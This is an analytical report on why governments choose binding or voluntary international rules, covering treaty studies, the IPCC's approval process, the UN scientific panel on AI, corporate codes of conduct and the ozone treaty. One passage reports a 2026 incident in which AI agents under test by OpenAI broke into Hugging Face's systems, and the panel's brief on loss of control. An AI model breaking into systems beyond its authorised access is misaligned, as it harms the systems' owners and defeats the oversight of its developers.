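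*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. It covers 224 quantitative studies and pools the results of the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that showed potential to improve results in the areas where treaties mostly failed.

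This result supports Downs and his co-authors on enforcement, but it doesn't settle the choice between binding and voluntary texts, because the pooled studies measured the effects of treaties without comparing them with voluntary texts of the same content. It also has the same selection problem as those studies. States that join a treaty usually differ from those that stay out, and negotiators add enforcement where the parties already want the rule to work. Trade treaties combine enforcement with reciprocity, since each country can withdraw its concessions if another cheats, so their success may not carry over to subjects without that leverage.

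A disagreement over the International Monetary Fund shows how large the selection problem can be. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted the article were much less likely to impose restrictions. When Jana von Stein re-examined this in 2005, allowing for the conditions that led states to accept the article, most of the apparent effect disappeared, because the states that promised were largely those that would have kept their payments open anyway.

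*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (edited by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) comes closest to comparing binding and non-binding commitments. Its fourteen case studies cover eight areas of environmental policy, from ozone to whaling. It concludes that non-binding commitments often influenced behaviour more, because governments were willing to make them clearer and more ambitious.

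The North Sea is a useful case because the same governments used both binding and voluntary agreements on the same problem. Under binding conventions from the 1970s, the countries around the sea had slowly agreed on limited controls. In 1987 their ministers adopted a voluntary declaration in London that called for cuts of about 50% in the nutrients reaching vulnerable areas between 1985 and 1995. Most of the countries met the target for phosphorus but fell far short for nitrogen, which comes largely from farming.

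This case has its own selection problem, since the editors chose the cases and ministers who sign an ambitious declaration are usually ready to act. Toxic algae and a seal epidemic also alarmed the public in 1988, so some of the cuts might have come without the declaration. The nitrogen result can support either side. A treaty would have made missing the 50% target a breach of law, but governments that expected trouble with their farmers would probably not have agreed to that target in a treaty.

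## Why scientific panels advise and do not decide

Expert reports appeal to governments largely because they create no obligations. If a finding automatically created a duty, every government with something to lose would fight over the finding, as happened with some Codex food standards once trade law gave them legal weight.

The experts also give up telling governments what to do, so that governments with opposing interests can all accept their account of the facts. Panels differ mainly in how much control governments have over the text. Governments that approve a summary sentence by sentence can't easily disown it, but they can press to remove sentences they dislike. Experts who write without government approval can be blunter, but governments can ignore them more easily.

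### Why an intergovernmental panel replaced a group of experts

In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that in the first half of the 21st century the world would warm by more than at any time in human history. They attended as individuals, not as representatives of governments. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had just seen governments agree on a convention to protect the ozone layer and wanted another for the climate. In July 1986 his organisation, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each appointed two of its six experts.

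*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) draws partly on interviews to explain why the group did not last. The group had no money, no specific list of questions and no duty to report to governments, or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors. One observer compared its members to private consultants. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who belonged to the group and later chaired the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

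Participants in the group's 1987 workshops nevertheless proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1 °C per decade. Agrawala objects that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgment and that scientists were not qualified to make it for everyone else.

Tolba had meanwhile written to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action, and the letter exposed a disagreement in Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported a convention but wanted governments to settle the contested science first. The Department of Energy, which was working on a rival assessment, rejected the Villach findings because they were "not prepared by government officials". The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, and the World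 Meteorological Organization had adopted the idea by June 1987.

The compromise gave the White House more time and made an eventual convention more feasible, as the other two agencies wanted. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, adds that the United States probably also wanted more control over any discussion of government action. In the IPCC's first years, an American official chaired the working group on policy responses.

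Other governments had reasons to prefer the new design. Bolin told a colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Climate change also involved the energy supply of every economy. Agrawala thinks the science of 1985 was strong enough for a basic convention but that no coalition of influential governments wanted one, whereas such coalitions had supported agreements on ozone and acid rain.

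Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, later said that many officials learned about climate change because the IPCC was intergovernmental, and that this made them readier to negotiate. According to Agrawala, the IPCC's intergovernmental status has also led many people to regard its summaries as politically negotiated, which has at times undermined their credibility.

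### Approving a summary line by line

The IPCC's authors write chapters that can run to thousands of pages and then condense them into a Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them, but they approve the summary line by line in a session that usually lasts about a week. Each sentence goes through roughly the same steps:

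1. The chair shows the authors' sentence on a screen.
2. Any delegation may object or propose other words.
3. The authors, who are in the room, judge whether the new words still match the chapters, and can refuse a change that does not.
4. When nobody objects any longer, the chair moves on to the next sentence.
5. If the objections continue, a smaller group works on the passage and brings back a new version. When that fails too, delegates usually shorten the passage or drop it.

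The rules also allow the IPCC to record a dissenting view, but its sessions aim for consensus, so a government can often get a claim softened or removed even when the chapters support it. It cannot add a claim that the chapters do not support. The least willing state therefore mainly influences what the summary leaves out.

Sometimes governments' objections only weaken a word. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait spent days contesting the finding that people were changing the climate. The delegates eventually dropped "appreciable" and agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence, which became the best-known finding of that assessment.

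The cuts of April 2014 went much deeper. Governments met in Berlin to approve the summary on mitigation (reducing emissions) while their negotiators were preparing for the Paris conference. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter to the organisers that delegates had removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He said one or two countries were sometimes enough to get a sentence deleted. He thought the delegates had a conflict of interest, though he did not accuse them of bad faith, because they were approving an assessment of negotiations in which they took part.

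Delegates in Berlin also removed figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Emerging economies did not want a new classification that others might use to ask more of them in Paris. Some of the report's authors conceded that the choice of groups has political implications, so the objection was not simply an attempt to hide data. The figures stayed in the longer report, which fewer officials read.

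The present dispute is about when the IPCC should finish its seventh assessment. The European Union, small island states and others want it done by 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will review their collective progress. India, China and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that have resisted, arguing that a rushed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part. Four sessions between January 2024 and October 2025 ended without an agreed timetable, and more than 600 authors began work without one.

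The argument about participation is partly persuasive, since rich countries have always supplied a large share of the authors. But a report published in 2029 would be too late for a review that ends in 2028, so governments that expect unwelcome findings can gain from delay without disputing the findings.

### How the UN's AI panel got its independence

In September 2024 governments decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, limited to civilian uses. They spent much of 2025 deciding how independent it should be. Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, drew up the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) in February. It envisaged independent experts chosen through an open process under a selection committee.

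Developing countries wanted a panel more like the IPCC. In March, China and their main negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 (2025), proposed a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by member states, with independent scientists in working groups under them. The bloc wanted a balance between "political legitimacy and scientific credibility" and strongly rejected the selection committee.

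The drafts moved back and forth between these positions. CADE, a civil society project, published summaries of them as they came out: *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

| Text (2025) | Role of governments | Who picks the experts | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
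| 19 March | Elect a 40-member advisory committee | Secretary-General appoints a separate 20-member expert committee | Synthesis of research trends |
| 15 May | Meet twice a year in a "Plenary on AI" that gives the panel input | A committee of 20, half of them elected by the plenary | "Policy-relevant" |
| 4 June | Discuss the panel's work once a year in the General Assembly | Secretary-General proposes 40 names, Assembly appoints | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
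| 26 August (adopted) | Discuss it up to twice a year in the General Assembly | As in June | As in June, with "evidence-based" assessments |

The June draft removed the government plenary and added the word "non-prescriptive". In their covering letter to delegations, Costa Rica and Spain described parts of the draft as "bridging proposals" on points of disagreement (United Nations, 2025). Governments seem to have traded a body that could have steered the panel for a limit on what the panel could tell them to do. But the drafters may simply have copied a phrase familiar from the IPCC.

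The final text of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" and any thematic briefs the panel considers necessary. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/325 without a vote.

The June changes reduced governments' influence over the panel's work, but not everyone thought they made the panel more independent. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights online, called the draft a "clear regression" because it removed the appointment committee and left governments with the final say over the panel's members.

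In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls that his side wanted only a "tenuous link" between governments and the panel, and that richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The bloc's March 2025 statement asked for a much stronger link, so his account may reflect the bloc's final position.

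The resolution contains no rules of procedure because, according to Oweke, the governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text "out of political expediency". In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides how experts handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The UN panel had no plenary, so there was no obvious body to make such rules.

When the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel in February 2026, the British representative urged them to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate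 and competence". Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee had a conflict of interest.

The UN panel in some ways resembles the advisory group that governments abandoned in 1988. Its experts write without a government plenary, and its secretariat depends on donations. But it has 40 members instead of six, and they present their work to governments every year.

### Reports without recommendations

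The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The panel found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, that a handful of companies and countries controlled the most advanced systems, and that nobody had a reliable way to control highly autonomous ones. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait for conclusive evidence that may come too late to act on.

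The members also said they did not yet know whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to growth across the economy, or how AI would affect employment overall. They had counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but found little evidence of how well any of them work.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters at the United Nations that the report's contents were "the minimum we all agree on". In the report, the members state more cautiously that they broadly agree and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa also said that forty people who have to agree "build toward the center", so experts still face a mild version of the consensus problem even without governments in the room.

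One reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, and another asked whether climate scientists had shown that description alone does not work. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. Ressa argued that the lack of prescriptions makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

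The United States voted against the panel even though its mandate was non-prescriptive. Newsday reports that the American delegate said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes could influence. The mandate may still have helped to keep the support of China and most other governments.

It is also hard to keep evidence separate from advice. The report includes the view that a "balanced approach" to governing AI would combine binding legislation with voluntary standards and commitments. It also calls a UN platform for dialogue "one promising option" and describes more sustained processes as necessary. These are mild recommendations, even if they are not labeled as such.

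The panel's speed is its clearest advantage over the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. On 21 September 2026 it released a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

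According to the same announcement, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". It is hard to imagine delegates approving that brief line by line within weeks, with the United States defending its companies and others using the incident against it. The speed also had drawbacks. The panel published the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

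Even annual reports may be too slow for this subject. In July Ressa said that the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult expert questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. In November Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with the use of tools.

### Doubts about the panel's independence and framing

The negotiators worried about influence from companies as well as governments, and they largely agreed on this point. An early version of the conflict-of-interest rule, published in June in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. The adopted resolution requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. It does not specify whether the disclosures must be public or when a member should stand aside. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are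 at large American technology companies and doubts that the panel can be fully protected from their employers' influence.

The four members from the companies cannot dictate the text of a forty-member panel, and without them the panel would know less about the systems it assesses. But outsiders cannot easily tell how the panel dealt with those members' interests when it discussed, for example, the concentration of power in their industry. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in July that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. The panel defends its independence largely by citing its members' status as UN experts, who promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

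Oweke writes that governments wanted to limit the UN to logistics because its agencies compete for mandates and money. The report nevertheless lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including the ITU and UNESCO. The editing staff answer to the panel on content, which reduces but doesn't remove the risk of agencies promoting themselves.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a different criticism, comparing the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. The OECD's 2019 AI Principles referred to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept the idea that people design a system to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning a designer. Salvaggio fears that a neutral-sounding definition will lead governments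 to regulate the technology and overlook the people responsible for it.

Salvaggio is right about the wording, but its effect on policy is uncertain. The panel's definition has no legal force, and he quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. He attributes the definition partly to Bengio's concern with AI systems that escape human control. But OECD governments had already removed the reference to human-defined objectives three years earlier, which suggests that the change did not begin with Bengio or the panel.

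### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads an older assessment produced outside the UN. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, Britain announced the project at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned him to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Governments nominate members of a panel that advises Bengio but does not approve the text, for which he and the writers are responsible.

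| | IPCC | UN scientific panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | Two UN organisations, with the General Assembly's endorsement | UN General Assembly | British government |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The 40 members | The chair and writers |
| Limits on content | Neutral on policy | Non-prescriptive; civilian AI only | General-purpose AI; no specific policy recommendations |
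| What follows | The climate treaty's parties use the reports in their reviews | The panel presents its findings at a yearly UN dialogue | Governments may discuss it at AI summits |

The British project started quickly because one government could commission it without negotiating a mandate with 192 others. But its standing depends on governments choosing to support it. The United States backed the first edition but, according to *Time*, declined to back the second. The second edition was still published, whereas an IPCC summary would have needed American delegates to agree or stay away.

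The two AI assessments reached similar conclusions, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the safety report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion whose participants saw the similar conclusions as a sign of convergence.

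### Preparing law or standing in for it

Some see non-binding reports as a step towards later law, and others see them as a way for governments to avoid making it. The IPCC's origin supports both views, because American officials who wanted a climate convention and officials who wanted to postpone one agreed to create the panel.

If the IPCC was meant to delay governments, it did not delay them for long. It first met in November 1988, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. The IPCC's working group on policy responses gave governments a place to discuss what the convention might contain before formal negotiations began. Ripert's testimony also supports the view that the IPCC helped, though governments might have negotiated anyway after the hot summer of 1988 and the public alarm that followed.

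Governments accepted binding emission targets at Kyoto in 1997, two years after the IPCC had found only a "discernible" human influence on the climate. By 2013 the panel considered it extremely likely that human activity was the main cause of recent warming, yet two years later governments adopted voluntary targets in Paris. The stronger evidence may have brought more countries into the agreement, but it did not make the targets binding. Scientific uncertainty, the only obstacle a panel can remove, was therefore not the main obstacle to binding targets.

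The UN's AI panel also has a weaker link to negotiations than the IPCC had. In 1988 the General Assembly asked the IPCC to suggest elements for a possible convention, but resolution 79/325 makes no such request of the AI panel. Even the plans for a non-binding follow-up became weaker during the drafting. The May 2025 version provided for consultations on a declaration that the Assembly would adopt. By the third revision the declaration had become a resolution, and CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the July text replaced that plan as well. The adopted text asks the chairs of the second UN dialogue, in 2027, to seek "common understandings on priority areas". None of these versions aimed for a binding agreement, so the changes were not a retreat from one, but the panel is now preparing evidence with no negotiation scheduled to use it.

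American policy is the best evidence against the view that the AI panel is a substitute for law. In 1986 a White House that opposed climate regulation could accept an international climate panel because it postponed decisions. If American officials had expected the AI panel to delay regulation in the same way, they would have had reason to support it. Instead, an administration that opposes international AI regulation voted against the panel in 2026, and its representative linked the panel to attempts to "regulate or stifle" the technology. The vote may also reflect a wider hostility to UN bodies, since it came a month after President Trump's order to withdraw from dozens of international bodies.

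So far the panel has neither led to any law nor visibly prevented one. At a review in its 2027–28 session, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. If governments let the dialogue lapse, the experts would still brief the Assembly, but governments would have no yearly meeting to discuss what to do about the findings.

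## Governments that host the leading companies

The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, and in November 2026 both it and the European Union objected to a draft UN resolution on the civilian governance of AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee passed the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. One explanation is that governments resist international rules on any technology when the costs fall mainly on their own companies.

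Suppose a safety rule would cost companies $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $19 billion, spread evenly over 190 states. If all the companies are based in two states, each of those states bears $5 billion of the cost, gains $0.1 billion and refuses. They lose little by staying out of the treaty, because their companies keep their foreign customers. The other 188 states gain $18.8 billion between them, so they could cover the two states' $9.8 billion loss and still be $9 billion better off. But they would have to agree on how to split the payment, and only the companies know what the rule would cost. If the companies put that figure at $25 billion, the rule's cost would appear to exceed its benefits.

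The argument is weaker if the other states control a market that the companies need, because those states can make compliance a condition of selling there.

### The UN code of conduct for transnational corporations

In December 1972 President Salvador Allende of Chile told the UN General Assembly that the American telephone company ITT had interfered in his country's politics. Over the next two years developing countries used their new majority in the UN to demand rules for multinational companies. In 1976 a UN commission of governments set up a working group to write a code of conduct by consensus. The commission wanted "effective international arrangements" but did not specify whether the code would be binding.

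Lawyers call the country where a company is based its home state, and a country where it invests a host state. Sauvant (2014), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, explains the talks in terms of the interests of three groups. He worked for the UN centre that supported the talks and interviewed many of the negotiators.

| Group | Rules for companies | Rules for how governments treat investors |
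|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, nearly all host states | Binding, with strong international follow-up | Few, and not binding |
| Western countries, the main home states | Voluntary, with weak follow-up | Strong, based on international law |
| Socialist countries | Strict, but with an exemption for their own state-owned firms | Little at stake, since few admitted foreign investors |

Developing countries supplied only about 2% of the world's foreign investment in the early 1980s, so strict rules for companies would have had little effect on their own firms, while rules on the treatment of investors would have restricted their governments. They therefore wanted firm rules for companies. Western countries were in the opposite position and wanted firm rules on how governments treated investors.

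The drafts left "shall" and "should" in square brackets throughout. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had supported an agreed statement of principles in 1975 but thought a binding treaty impossible in the near future. Negotiators tacitly expected a voluntary code, though they never formally settled the matter. Developing countries wanted a binding code, but that was never the aim of the negotiation as a whole, so the code does not count as a retreat. It is harder to explain why governments could not agree even on a voluntary text.

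Negotiators found it easier to agree on rules for companies than on protections for investors. The United Nations' *International framework for transnational corporations* (1992) reports that they had drafted most of the code's rules for companies by 1981 and agreed on two thirds of its 71 provisions by 1982. The main remaining disputes were about how governments should treat investors. Western governments wanted "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for nationalised property and access to international arbitration, while developing countries offered "appropriate" compensation under their own laws. Western governments also feared that even a weak follow-up body might grow into a tribunal for their companies.

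In 1985 a group of advisers from business, trade unions, universities and non-governmental organisations agreed on compromise wording for the main disputes, assuming the code would be voluntary. Governments did not adopt it. In May 1990 the Mexican chair, Miguel Marín Bosch, asked Western delegates for wording they could accept and used their suggestions, especially the American and British ones, in his own draft. The United States and Britain rejected that draft too; Marín Bosch recalls that it simply "did not smell right" to them.

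In March 1991 the State Department instructed American embassies to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations" on the UN's draft code of conduct for transnational corporations, which it called "a relic of another era". It told them to approach officials responsible for investment and avoid those who dealt with the UN. Consultations in July 1992 found that neither developed nor developing countries wanted to continue, and the UN abandoned the code.

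By then the home states had a better alternative to the code. Bilateral investment treaties bind a host government to protect the other country's investors, usually let those investors take the government to international arbitration, and place no duties on companies. Sauvant counts 131 such treaties by 1980 and 371 by the end of the 1980s. They gave Western governments the investor protections they wanted from the code, in a stronger form than the code would have had.

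The refusal of 1990 is good evidence for the home-state explanation, because the American and British governments rejected a voluntary text that contained their own wording. The deadlock of the early 1980s is weaker evidence, since both sides refused concessions. The developing countries' interest in the code had also faded by 1990. After the debt crisis of 1982, they needed foreign capital and competed for it. Multinational Monitor (1990) quotes the head of the UN centre, who counted 83 expropriations of foreign investments in 1975 and one in 1985. Marín Bosch never found out whether developing countries would have accepted his last draft.

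A home state's policy can also change when its government does. In the late 1970s social democrats governed West Germany and Britain, and Democrats held the White House. Trade unions feared that companies would move jobs abroad and pressed these governments for international rules. The elections of Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and Ronald Reagan in 1980 changed the policy of two of the largest home states, though the companies based there were much the same.

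### The OECD Guidelines and their national contact points

Western governments had meanwhile written a voluntary text, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which ministers adopted in June 1976. It covers subjects such as disclosure, competition, tax and labour relations. A Finnish trade unionist who took part in the UN talks later called the Guidelines a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code. They partly satisfied the unions and showed how far home states were willing to go.

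The OECD Guidelines are voluntary for companies, but a binding Council Decision requires every participating government to run a national contact point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. Since 2000, any interested party, including a campaign group, has been able to complain about a company. The contact point decides whether the case deserves attention, offers to mediate if it does, and publishes a statement at the end.

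A national contact point under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises cannot make a company attend mediation, award compensation to victims or impose a fine. The OECD committee that oversees the Guidelines can clarify what they mean, but cannot rule on a particular company's conduct. Many contact points also belong to economics or trade ministries, which help the same companies abroad.

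In 2009 the British contact point found that Vedanta, a mining company then listed in London, had failed to consult the Dongria Kondh, an indigenous people in eastern India, about a planned bauxite mine. Vedanta supplied no evidence and rejected the finding. The Indian government blocked the mine a year later under its own forest laws. Canada has tried to give its contact point more leverage by withdrawing diplomatic support from companies that refuse to take part, as it did with the mining company China Gold in 2015.

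Trade unions and governments brought 30 requests for clarification of the Guidelines to the OECD by the end of 1999, and the contact points received around 300 complaints between 2000 and 2013, nearly all from unions and campaign groups. This shows that the Guidelines are useful to critics of companies, but not how often companies changed their conduct.

### From the Global Compact to new treaty talks

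After the code failed, the UN turned to partnership with business. Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed a "global compact" to business leaders at Davos in January 1999 and launched it in July 2000. Members pledge to support a list of principles, now ten, on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report each year on their progress. The UN expels companies that don't report, but it does not check whether the reports are true. In *Bluewashing the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash followed nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and found that members did worse than non-members on costly aspects of conduct and improved only on superficial ones.

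In 2003 a UN sub-commission of human rights experts approved draft Norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. Business organisations campaigned against them, and in 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, declared that the draft had no legal standing. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, to find an approach that governments and companies would accept.

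The result was the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies are expected to identify and address the harm they may cause. The move from the Norms to the Principles is the closest this history comes to a retreat, although governments had never shared the experts' aim of making the rules binding. Ruggie also intended national governments to write parts of the Principles into law.

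Some governments still wanted a treaty. On 26 June 2014 the Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate "an international legally binding instrument" on companies and human rights, as Ecuador and South Africa had proposed. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan voted against, while China, India and Russia voted in favour. The next day the Council adopted by consensus a Norwegian resolution that continued the voluntary work.

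This time the mandate is binding, so a voluntary outcome would be a clear retreat. But governments have not produced an outcome of either kind:

- **2020:** *Multinationals and human rights*, an article on the sixth round, lists China, Britain and the European Union among those still rejecting the text. China had voted for the talks, but it now had many multinationals of its own.
- **2025:** Sudhoff (2025), in *UN negotiations caught between corporate lobby and the struggle for global justice*, counts 63 states at the eleventh round, about a third of the UN's members. In the UK government's *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, Britain reaffirmed its commitment to the Guiding Principles.
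- **2026:** Before the twelfth round in October, CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations that supports a treaty, called the engagement of the European Union "crucial" and asked negotiators to put substance before speed.

### The Multilateral Agreement on Investment

Home states do not oppose all binding rules, as their attempt to write a treaty on foreign investment shows. In May 1995 OECD ministers opened talks on a Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which would have placed duties on governments. Canner's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* lists its three pillars: protection for investors, fewer restrictions on investment and effective settlement of disputes.

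Business groups supported the plan. The United States Council for International Business lobbied for strong investor protection, and in 1997 its president told American officials that the council would oppose any binding obligations on labour or the environment in the same agreement. Later drafts referred to the OECD Guidelines, but the Guidelines would have remained voluntary.

The talks missed their 1997 deadline, and governments extended it by a year. In April 1998 they accepted a six-month pause because agreement was still far off (Rugman, *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*). France pulled out that October, and the negotiations ended by the end of the year.

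The home-state explanation does not account for the treaty's failure, since nearly all the participants were home states whose companies it would have protected. Most of them were also large host states, and the treaty would have limited their own laws. France wanted to protect its film and music industries. European governments wanted the United States to stop penalising foreign companies that used confiscated property in Cuba. Governments added so many exceptions that, according to Global Autonomy, many people thought the treaty merely repeated existing law.

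Campaigners in many countries also opposed the treaty, and they could point to a 1997 case in which the American company Ethyl used a similar clause in the North American trade agreement to challenge Canada's restrictions on a petrol additive. Canada settled in 1998, lifting the restrictions and paying Ethyl about $13 million. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, thinks the critics misjudged several of the treaty's likely effects but played an important part in its failure, along with disagreements among the governments. The two causes are hard to separate, because domestic campaigners helped to persuade France to leave the negotiations.

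The failure hurt investors less than the failure of the UN code hurt those who wanted rules for companies, because governments kept signing bilateral treaties that protected investors. Sauvant counts 1,862 of these treaties by the end of the 1990s, and most of them constrained poorer host states. When foreign investors began to bring cases against the United States and Canada, both governments narrowed the protections in the model treaties they issued in 2004.

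Home states sometimes want binding rules for their own companies. A state that has already restricted its companies gains if their foreign competitors face the same restrictions. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, which put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that could still pay bribes. Washington proposed an international agreement at the UN, but few other governments supported it, and the General Assembly took no action in 1979. OECD governments adopted a binding convention in 1997.

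### The argument from technical knowledge

Companies usually defend voluntary codes by arguing that they know their own operations far better than any regulator does, and rarely by citing the cost of binding rules. They say they will share what they know more freely if nobody can use it against them in court. A treaty written without that knowledge might forbid harmless conduct and miss dangerous conduct, and would be hard for governments to correct.

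The UN talks give this some support. Sten Niklasson, the Swede who chaired the working group, recalls that many countries sent delegates with only "the faintest idea of the practical issues". The OECD revised its voluntary Guidelines five times between 1979 and 2011. It added chapters on subjects such as human rights and dropped one on financing, apparently because nobody could make it concrete without interfering too much in how companies operate.

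One reply is that regulators often lack information because governments have chosen not to require it. The UN commission began work on international standards for company accounts, partly so that governments could see what multinationals were doing. When the UN set up an expert group for this purpose in 1982, its mandate allowed it only to encourage countries to make their standards comparable, not to set standards itself.

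Knowing something also doesn't give a company a reason to act on it. Companies are well placed to notice when a competitor breaks the OECD Guidelines, but by 2014 only one company appeared to have brought a complaint against another. Complexity hasn't prevented binding rules that favour investors, either. Arbitrators in investment cases regularly decide technical disputes over mines, power stations and chemicals after hearing experts from both sides.

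Frontier AI companies also use this argument to defend their voluntary safety pledges. It is stronger in their case because outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. But a government could require developers to hand over their test results without first knowing how to design the tests.

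## When international rules do become binding

Governments sometimes accept binding rules about a technology, even when their own companies sell it. The clearest example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Other binding rules cover aviation, nuclear accidents and the bribery of foreign officials. Governments have also made one set of voluntary standards, against money laundering, harder to ignore than many treaties.

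### Ozone: a trade penalty and a vote that binds everyone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that required little beyond research and cooperation. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal that developed countries would halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998.

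The United States pushed for a treaty limiting CFCs even though it relied heavily on them. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American industry used a third of the world's CFCs, and more than $128 billion of installed equipment in the country depended on them. But the United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and further domestic limits looked likely. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that American producers preferred uniform international rules to domestic ones that their foreign competitors would escape.

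The industry was also small enough to change course quickly. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits that decision with breaking the companies' united opposition. Soon after governments signed the protocol, thirteen producers from around the world pooled their testing of substitutes. They still competed to sell them, and DuPont alone spent more than $45 million on substitutes in 1989. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the companies losing the CFC market were also best placed to make the substitutes.

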